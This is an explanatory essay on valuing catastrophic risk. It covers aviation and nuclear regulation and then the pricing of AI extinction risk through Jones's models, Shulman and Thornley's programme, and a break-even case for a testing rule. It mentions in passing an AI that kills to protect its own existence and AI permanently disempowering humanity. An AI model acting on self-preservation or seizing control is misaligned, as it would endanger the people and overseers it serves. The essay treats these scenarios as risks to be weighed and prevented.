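In 1996 vapour ignited in a nearly empty fuel tank on TWA Flight 800, and the plane exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The FAA spent the next decade trying to eliminate sources of sparks, but inspectors kept finding new ones, such as a loose screw that could fall into a fuel pump. In 2008 the agency also required airlines to make the vapour less likely to explode, which they could do by lowering the oxygen level in the tank.

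In *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), the FAA expected one explosion per 100 million flight hours without new measures. The passenger aircraft affected would fly 364 million hours by 2042, so there would be 3.64 explosions. The work on sparks would prevent half of them, leaving about 1.8. The rule would prevent only about 1.5 of those because airlines needed years to install the equipment.

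An explosion in flight would kill 142 people on average. At $5.5 million per death, and with the cost of the aircraft and the investigation included, the loss would be $841 million. An explosion on the ground would kill 14 people and cost $115 million. Since the agency expected 80% of explosions to happen in flight, the average loss was

0.8 × $841 million + 0.2 × $115 million = $696 million

The FAA added $292 million because a crash would put some people off flying for a while. With this included, preventing 1.5 explosions was worth about $1.5 billion, or $657 million after discounting at 7% a year. The rule would cost $1,012 million, so it failed the cost-benefit test by $355 million.

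The agency adopted the rule anyway. It argued that the benefits had about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the costs, and that preventing a single crash with 190 people on board by 2012 would be enough. This argument is weak because the average already includes the cases in which the rule prevents several early crashes. It also includes the cases in which the rule prevents no crashes, which have a probability of about 22% if explosions are independent.

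The FAA's better defence was that its own figures were uncertain. If the work on sparks prevented only a quarter of explosions, the benefits would be $989 million, almost equal to the cost. The result also depended on the price per death, and the rule would have broken even at about $10.6 million. The department's current price of $14.2 million is roughly $9 million in 2007 dollars. At that price, the benefits would still fall just short of the cost, but they would exceed it with a discount rate of 3%.

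A White House commission complained in 1997 that crashes were too rare for safety measures to pass cost-benefit tests easily. Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price* quotes its advice that cost alone should not be "dispositive". But if crashes really are rare, a new measure will save few people, and the money may save more elsewhere. The complaint is therefore persuasive only where the accident record understates the danger.

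The FAA would have had to estimate that danger even if it had used a threshold instead of cost-benefit analysis. An airline association asked the agency to apply the usual limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours to fuel tanks. The FAA refused because human error and other unpredictable causes made it impossible to estimate the probability of sparks accurately. Yet its cost-benefit analysis assumed one explosion per 100 million flight hours, which is ten times the limit.

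### Filters for nuclear reactors

A nuclear accident may expose a large population to small doses of radiation, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prices the dose. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person. NRC (2022) multiplies a VSL of $9.0 million by the risk of fatal cancer from one person-rem:

$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220

which it rounds to $5,200. The earlier figure was $2,000, from a VSL of $3 million and a risk of 0.00073. With the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, it would be about $8,200.

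If an accident gives 10,000 people 0.1 rem each, the total is 1,000 person-rem, which would cause 0.58 deaths on average and count as a $5.2 million loss. The total would be the same if 1,000 people received one rem each. The NRC's conversion therefore includes no catastrophe aversion.

After three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, the NRC considered new vents for 31 American reactors of similar design. Operators open a vent to release pressure before it bursts the containment building, but radioactive material can escape with the steam. A filter would trap much of it. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* gives these estimates for the two containment designs, in millions of 2012 dollars:

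| Option | Cost | Benefits, best estimate | Benefits, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vents, Mark I reactors | 72–95 | 18–22 | 66–83 |
| Stronger vents, Mark II reactors | 52–110 | 6.2–7.5 | 24–29 |
| Stronger vents with filters, both designs | 520–670 | 42–87 | 160–230 |

The filters failed the cost-benefit test even on the high estimate. The NRC's staff still recommended them, citing benefits they had not priced, such as easier emergency planning and an extra barrier if other defences failed. By the staff's own calculation, those benefits would have to be worth as much as $630 million for the filters to pass. The staff gave each benefit a "high value" but did not show that together they were worth close to that much.

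A higher VSL would not have justified the cost of the filters. Most of the priced benefits came from avoiding property damage, and even if all the benefits in the best estimate had been tripled, they would have covered only about half of the lowest cost.

On 19 March 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without filters. They voted three to two to put off a decision on filters (National Geographic, *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters*, 2013), and in 2015 they ended the work without requiring any. Japan and much of Europe require filters, but American utilities called them unnecessary and expensive (Daly, *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents*, 2013). On the best estimate, the costs of the vents the commissioners ordered also exceeded the benefits, though by a much smaller sum.

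### Break-even analysis

Officials have even less to go on when the danger is terrorism, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the probability first. The analyst calculates how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, and officials then decide whether the real probability is higher. If C is the yearly cost of the measure, L the loss from one attack and s the share of attacks it would stop,

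break-even number of attempted attacks a year = C / (s × L)

The White House's Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation when analysts can't put a figure on important benefits, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for many of its rules.

One example comes from the FAA's decisions after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people. In an account quoted by Government Executive, Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general until 1996, said the FAA's head of security told her that the bombing had cost $1 billion and that preventing another such attack would cost $5 billion over ten years.

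The yearly cost was therefore $500 million. If the measures stopped every bomb, they would break even with five attempts in a decade. If they stopped half, breaking even would take ten. American airlines had suffered far fewer, so the FAA's reluctance looked reasonable.

The price of a death moderately affects the break-even number of attacks. At the $2.5 million the department used in 1993, the 270 deaths account for $675 million of the $1 billion loss. Doubling that price would raise the loss to about $1.7 billion and lower the break-even number from five attacks to three.

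The size of the attack matters more. On 11 September 2001, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. At the same $2.5 million per death, the loss of life alone comes to about $7.5 billion, more than the ten-year cost of the measures. Bomb detection might not have stopped the hijackers, but an analyst who assumed the next attack would be like the last would have badly underestimated L.

Break-even analysis is most useful when there is some record to compare its answer with. In slides on the vents decision, the NRC estimated that a filtered vent would cost $16.1 million per reactor. Its benefits would be worth $1.6 million if an accident damaged a reactor's core once in 50,000 years of operation, and $16.5 million if that happened once in 5,000 years. A vent without a filter would cost $2.0 million, and its benefits would be worth $0.9 million at the lower accident rate and $9.4 million at the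 higher one.

On these figures, the plain vent's benefits equal its cost if core damage happens about once in 23,000 years of operation. The filter adds $14.1 million to the cost but relatively little to the benefits, so the extra money is worth spending only if damage happens at least once in about 2,500 years.

By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for a combined 14,500 years or so, with three major core accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident in about 4,800 years of reactor operation. At that rate the vents were justified but the filters were not, which matches what the commissioners decided. But three accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and a fourth would have raised it to one in about 3,600 years.

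## The case for pricing AI catastrophe in the same way

Some economists and philosophers think that regulators can price the risk of an AI catastrophe the way they price the risk of faulty brakes. Suppose a measure lowers the probability that AI kills everyone in the United States by one in a million. With a population of 330 million, the measure prevents 330 deaths on average. At $14.2 million per death, the measure is worth about $4.7 billion.

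The measure has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving any lives, but if it works, it will save everybody. The calculation leaves out catastrophe aversion, foreigners and future generations.

Such dangers are often called existential risks. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers. A war that killed five billion people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The VSL puts a price on each death, so it would assign such a war a very high cost whether or not civilisation recovered.

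### Posner's two prices

The federal judge Richard Posner made an early case for this approach in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. The book, which Parson (2007) reviews in *The Big One*, covers dangers such as asteroid impacts and a runaway chain reaction. In a talk that *Reason* reported, Posner imagined a terrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the deaths would cost $700 trillion, and he added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That research would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of the plague by 1 in 500,000.

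According to Mises Daily, Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, less than his figure for the plague. The total was lower because he used a much lower price, about $50,000 per life, for a disaster as improbable as a particle accelerator destroying the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about such accelerators, objects that a life isn't worth less when the threat to it is less likely. At the article's $5 million per life, the deaths of the 6.8 billion people then alive would cost $34 quadrillion.

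The article is right that the VSL in the formula barely changes when the risks are small. But $5 million was an American figure, and people in poorer countries would pay less for the same safety.

### A case that leaves out future generations

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because many voters reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do.

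In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of at least one such catastrophe in the next 100 years at 17%. AI is the largest contributor, at 10%. If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance is 1.85% per decade. Since at least five-ninths of the world's population would die, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years.

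Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 deaths prevented

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $646 billion estimate uses a value of $7 million per statistical life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. It also discounts the benefits at 7% a year, as if they all arrived at the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme would be worth $517 billion even if nobody else counted. Using the current value of $14.2 million raises the $646 billion to $1.31 trillion, more than three times the programme's cost.

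The assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is much less secure than the arithmetic. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but acknowledge they haven't fully defended the claim. The programme would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points.

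Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, and the calculation can be checked against past pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

AI has no comparable record, but its share of the programme is small. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for governance and safety research, including work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). By their conservative method, this spending would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

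Their approach also limits what governments should spend. If a measure cost $1 trillion and achieved the same 0.1-point cut, the United States should not pay for it alone, though a group of countries might. Bunkers that helped a few survivors rebuild civilisation would save too few living people to pass the test. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens were willing to pay for humanity's future. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

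The Australian minister Andrew Leigh also defends using cost-benefit analysis to assess extinction risk. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), he concedes that unknown probabilities make the method harder to apply, but argues that abandoning it would remove a disciplined way to consider how large the loss would be.

### More than a year's income

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the VSL to AI alone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with a simple calculation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). The payment can exceed a year's income because it protects all the years a person has left. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP.

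At the current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $142,000 per person. That is about 20 months of output per head, or roughly 8% of GDP a year for 20 years. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. If a programme would remove only half of it, they should pay at most half as much.

Jones compares this with what Americans gave up during Covid-19. The mortality risk was about 0.3%, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activities to avoid the disease. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The pandemic shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a danger they can see, but it is weaker evidence of what they would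 accept to avoid a danger that many of them doubt.

### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones models a typical person who divides her income, y, between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. She spends x on safety during a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x). If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which has a value of V. She chooses x to maximise

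u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

where u is the utility she gets from consumption and β discounts the future. The risk depends on spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption per person.

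The model gives these results for the best share of GDP to spend each year:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% |
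| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

Better safety technology can mean less spending, because it finishes the job sooner. Using $14.2 million per life in the same equation gives 19.6%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from five to 20 years. The share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0% to 99%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

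### An error in the units

These shares are too high by the standard of Jones's own simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, that spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million per life.

The mismatch arises because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so it counts ten years of payments as only one. Correcting this divides the benefit of each dollar by ten. In the baseline, the first dollar spent then brings only about 42 cents of benefits, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, and in more than three-quarters of the simulations.

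The simple sum isn't affected, and the corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is high enough. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the risk over ten years exceeds about 2.4%, or 1.7% at $14.2 million per life. If the risk is 5%, the optimal level of spending in the corrected model is about 12% of GDP a year at the current price.

Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that line. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list an estimate of 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. These estimates cover longer or less definite periods than Jones's ten years.

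The other uncertain number is how much spending would reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $400 billion would lower the probability of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion programme to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. Some of the difference may arise because their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but both assumptions are guesses.

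A break-even calculation makes it unnecessary to choose between them. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026). At $14.2 million per life, spending that much once is worthwhile if it takes at least 1 in 15,000 off the probability that everyone in the country dies.

Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." He may well be right, even though his model overstates the amount. Shulman and Thornley, citing an estimate for 2020, put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. The first few billion dollars would probably buy much more safety per dollar than the next few hundred billion.

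### What AI might give in return

A regulator who prices the deaths AI might cause should also count its possible benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version published 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth and longer lives.

Suppose that each year of using advanced AI permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times her annual consumption. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% gain is worth it. If the risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and people should stop using the AI immediately.

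At a 1% risk, people should continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With risk aversion of one, doubling a person's income adds the same amount to her well-being however rich she is. In that case, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of two, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

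In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, or if it makes everyone infinitely rich. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
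|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling. With risk aversion of two, and present consumption set at 1, a person's yearly well-being at consumption c is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If living standards would otherwise stay the same, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth. But ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

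Longer lives have no such ceiling, because extra years of life are what extinction would take away. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer. Part of the gain comes from a larger population, since Jones keeps the birth rate the same while fewer people die.

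An average also leaves out disagreement about the gamble. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it than rich people would. In an article from Stanford GSB (2024), he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

### A much stricter answer

The economists Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion. They imagine a planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI-run economy that grows 30% a year but carries a risk of human extinction at the start. With a discount rate of 3% and risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept an extinction risk of no more than 0.28%.

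The limit depends heavily on risk aversion. It falls to about 0.001% at a risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% at 1. At 0.7, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the discounted benefits of growth are infinite.

Growiec and Prettner are much stricter than Jones partly because of risk aversion, but also because they value life much more highly relative to consumption. They measure well-being from the level of consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. On this scale, people are already so close to maximum well-being that growth can add almost nothing. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's ratio of six comes from the ordinary VSL, so Growiec and Prettner's baseline implies a VSL roughly 70 times as high. Using Jones's ratio in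 their calculation, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what society should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI development. Even with risk aversion of one, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. Giving up that much would set living standards back by only about seven years in an economy growing at 30% a year. This result depends much less on how they measure well-being, and using Jones's ratio lowers the figure only to about 80%. A planner who would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than give up AI should therefore still pay most of society's income to remove a 10% chance.

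## Objections to pricing an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe has never happened, could kill everyone at once and may pose a much larger risk to each person than road crashes do. Critics therefore doubt that a price developed for road safety can cover it.

### Risks too large for the rate

Applying the VSL to a whole country gives a sum that nobody could pay. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to about $4,700 trillion, or roughly 150 years of the country's output. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) warn that the VSL is a "local measure", meaning it holds only for small changes in risk.

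A utility function can show how far the VSL overshoots. The economist Martin Weitzman used a suitable one in his work on climate change, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If c is a person's consumption as a multiple of its present level, then with the values he suggests her utility is

u(c) = 101 − 1/c

while she is alive and zero if she is dead. Her utility today is 100, and her VSL is 100 times her yearly consumption. Suppose she consumes $100,000 a year, so that her VSL is $10 million. To remove a risk p of dying, she would give up a share w of this year's consumption, up to the point where

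101 − 1/(1 − w) = 100(1 − p)

which gives w = 100p / (1 + 100p). If she spreads the payment evenly over 20 years, and interest is ignored, each 100 in the answer becomes a 5.

| Risk removed | Risk × VSL | Most she would pay within a year | Most she would pay over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100 | $99.90 | $100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $91,000 | $667,000 |

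For a 0.001% risk of death, the kind that road engineers deal with, multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life gives almost exactly what a person would pay to avoid it. For a 1% risk, the result is about right if she has 20 years to pay, but double what it should be if she has one. For a 10% risk, it is too high in both cases.

When somebody else imposes the risk on her, multiplying it by the VSL gives too low a figure instead of too high a one. Over 20 years, she would pay $667,000 to remove a 10% risk but would want $2.5 million to accept one. If the public has a right not to be exposed to danger by AI companies, the relevant sum is $2.5 million, and the VSL calculation gives less than half of that.

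Analysts can adjust the VSL for the size of the risk. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation*, a study of epidemic control, uses a lower VSL for larger risks because the risk of death in its model could change by nearly 1% in a single year. Most proposals for AI safety would change the risk by much less. By simple multiplication, removing a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 to the woman, and she would pay about $9,100 for it even if she had to find the money within a year. The objection therefore matters for estimates of how much a country should spend in total, but hardly at all for single measures.

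### When everyone dies together

Human extinction would leave nobody to inherit, grieve or pay compensation, as people can after a fatal road accident. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones had to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses. Martin and Pindyck's model doesn't resolve this problem, because it deals with pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged.

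The VSL, however, measures what people would pay to reduce a risk beforehand, while everyone is still alive. A person's 1% chance of dying is the same whether they would die alone or with everybody else. An extinction risk also falls on everyone equally, a condition that many ordinary risks don't meet.

People might pay more to avoid dying together than to avoid dying alone. Suppose a mother's utility is 100 if she lives and 20 if she dies and leaves her savings to her children. An ordinary death lowers her utility by 80. If her children would die too, the savings are useless and her utility falls by 100, so she would pay 25% more to avoid the same risk. The 25% leaves out what she would pay to protect the children themselves.

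Chevalier looks for evidence in what the United States spends on defence against asteroids. She puts the cost at a generous $3 billion and guesses that the programme halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000:

$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $735,000 per death prevented

which she rounds to $750,000. This is far below any official American VSL. But over 40% of the risk in her calculation comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, and she counts each of these as killing the whole population. Without them, the price is about $1.2 million.

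Even the corrected figure for the asteroid budget is low, but a budget is a poor guide to what people want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether a government spends enough on such a small risk. The asteroid budget is therefore better evidence of what governments are likely to spend on AI than of what safety is worth to the public.

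### More than one catastrophe

Other dangers besides AI could kill a large part of humanity. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Martin and Pindyck show that governments can make mistakes by assessing such dangers one at a time.

Suppose two disasters are certain to happen later unless somebody prevents them. Each would halve consumption, and preventing each one costs 35% of consumption. With risk aversion of two, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either disaster, but only 60% to prevent both. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once people have paid for the first, the second is worth only 33% of what they have left and still costs 35%, so they should prevent one disaster and accept the other.

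The second disaster also makes the first more worth preventing. If the first were the only one, people would give up 33% of their consumption to stop it, not 40%. They would expect to be richer later, so the disaster's losses would matter less to them. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which the first looks by far the best to prevent, yet the best policy is to prevent the other two instead.

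These effects depend on the size of the sacrifice. In this example, giving up 35% of consumption makes the next dollar 2.4 times as painful to lose, while giving up 1% makes it only 2% more painful. A government that spends 1% of GDP on AI safety can therefore ignore these effects, but if it plans to spend 15% on AI safety and another 10% on pandemics, it has to consider the two together.

### The dismal theorem

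Weitzman raised a more radical objection, that the expected loss from a catastrophe may be infinite. He guessed that global warming had about a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C within two centuries or so, and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C, but called these figures "wildly uncertain".

An analyst has only limited data from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. If she allows for errors in that estimate, extreme outcomes become much more likely than they would be if she knew the true spread. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Worse outcomes are still rarer, but the harm they do can grow just as fast. This made-up example uses a utility of −1/c, with no lower limit for death:

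| Consumption falls to | Probability | Utility lost | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.09 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 0.099 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 10,000 | 999 | 0.0999 |

Each additional row adds about 0.1, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman proved his "dismal theorem" by similar reasoning for a related quantity, the value of an extra unit of future consumption.

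Putting a finite value on survival keeps the total from growing without limit. With the earlier function, 101 − 1/c, a person can lose at most 100 units, by dying. The third row then adds only 0.01, later rows add less, and the total is 0.2. If survival were worth 1,000 times yearly consumption instead of 100, the total would be 0.3. Weitzman thought 100 was roughly right for an individual and that the figure for civilisation as a whole was presumably much higher, but nobody knows what it is.

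The economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs special assumptions. Harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and probabilities must fall too slowly to offset it. If each row in the example were 100 times rarer than the one before, instead of ten times, the total would settle at about 0.1. He also thought that assuming unlimited harm led to absurd choices, such as spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 100 billion billion.

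Nordhaus's best point against Weitzman's dismal theorem is that it leaves out whether policy could prevent the catastrophe. If no defence could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is no reason to spend more on defence. The same is true of any AI catastrophe that money can't prevent.

The evidence from climate economics is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* examines three widely used models and finds that two do not support the theorem, while the third does at low discount rates. Estimates from the wider literature give the theorem qualified support.

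For AI, the infinite result disappears once the VSL is used to give each death a finite price, because the number of deaths cannot exceed the number of people. Weitzman later wrote that the theorem's main value was as a "warning flag" to take extreme outcomes seriously. That warning applies to AI, because an analyst who considers only the most likely outcome will leave out nearly all of the expected deaths.

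### Probabilities that nobody can count

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest on judgement alone, and they differ enormously. Road safety officials, by contrast, can count crashes, and even nuclear regulators have three major accidents to work from.

The median of 5% that Jones cites comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer was 16.2%. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability, so an analyst who gives every answer equal weight should use the mean. A measure that removes a fixed share of the risk is then worth about three times as much as it would be using the median.

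Some well-known figures in AI give higher estimates:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% for a catastrophic outcome and a range of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.
- Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within a decade, as Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.
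- Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Superforecasters, by contrast, have given 0.38%. Some of the gap comes from differences in the period and the event, but not all of it.

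Asking more forecasters doesn't necessarily make an estimate more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 AI models. The median was 10%, and 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human experts gave. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

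The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median forecast date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about the automation of labour instead of machines that could do most human jobs.

Shendruk argues that extinction probabilities sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A regulator who refuses to use a probability may end up treating the risk as zero, which is also a guess.

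The survey question also combines two outcomes that anyone pricing deaths needs to separate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of human control, which people could survive in comfort. The VSL assigns no cost to loss of control unless people die. If half of the researchers' 5% refers to loss of control without deaths, the calculation should use only 2.5%.

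Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They argue that evidence for one step towards it, such as an AI system causing serious harm, is not evidence for the rest. The harm would also have to spread, continue despite every attempt to stop it and leave no survivors able to recover. If a catastrophe needed six such steps, and each had a 50% chance of following from the last, the probability would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Other routes to the same outcome would raise the total probability.

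The economist Joshua Gans is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that a superintelligent AI would kill people only if it feared for its own existence, and that people won't threaten a machine so valuable to them. This addresses the risk of an AI that kills to protect itself, but not the risk of an AI that causes disaster while pursuing a badly chosen goal, or of people who use AI to kill, a danger Gans takes seriously.

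### Break-even for a testing rule

Break-even analysis avoids choosing one of these probabilities. For example, a rule could require independent experts to test the most capable AI models before release. Suppose the tests cost $1 billion a year and delay new models by a month, and that a year's delay would cost the country 1% of GDP, or $310 billion. A month's delay then costs about $26 billion, which brings the cost of the rule to about $27 billion a year, or $270 billion over a decade.

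Dividing that by the value of all American lives gives the cut in risk that would justify it:

$270 billion / ($14.2 million × 330 million) = about 0.0058%, or 1 in 17,000

Officials can then ask what share of catastrophes the tests would have to prevent. The answer depends on the probability that AI would otherwise kill everyone in the country during the decade:

| Probability without the rule | Share of catastrophes the tests must prevent |
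|---|---|
| 0.001% | More than all of them |
| 0.01% | 58% |
| 0.38% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.12% |
| 16.2% | 0.04% |

People who disagree strongly about the danger can therefore agree on the rule. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should support testing if it would stop one catastrophe in 66. A sceptic who rejects the rule must believe that the risk is far below 0.38% or that the tests would achieve almost nothing.

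The second belief is not unreasonable. Nobody has measured how much any safety measure lowers the risk of extinction. The tests might miss the dangerous models, or even do harm, for example by giving an advantage to a less careful developer in a country without the rule. If the tests prevented one catastrophe in 100 but that advantage caused two, the rule would make things worse at any VSL.

The test is also too easy to pass. With a 5% risk, a measure that cost ten times as much would only have to stop one catastrophe in 87. No evidence we have now can distinguish a measure that does so from one that does nothing, so a government that funded every measure likely to pass could waste a lot of money. The calculation makes a good case for taking some action on AI, but a government can't use it to choose between a testing rule and, say, more research.

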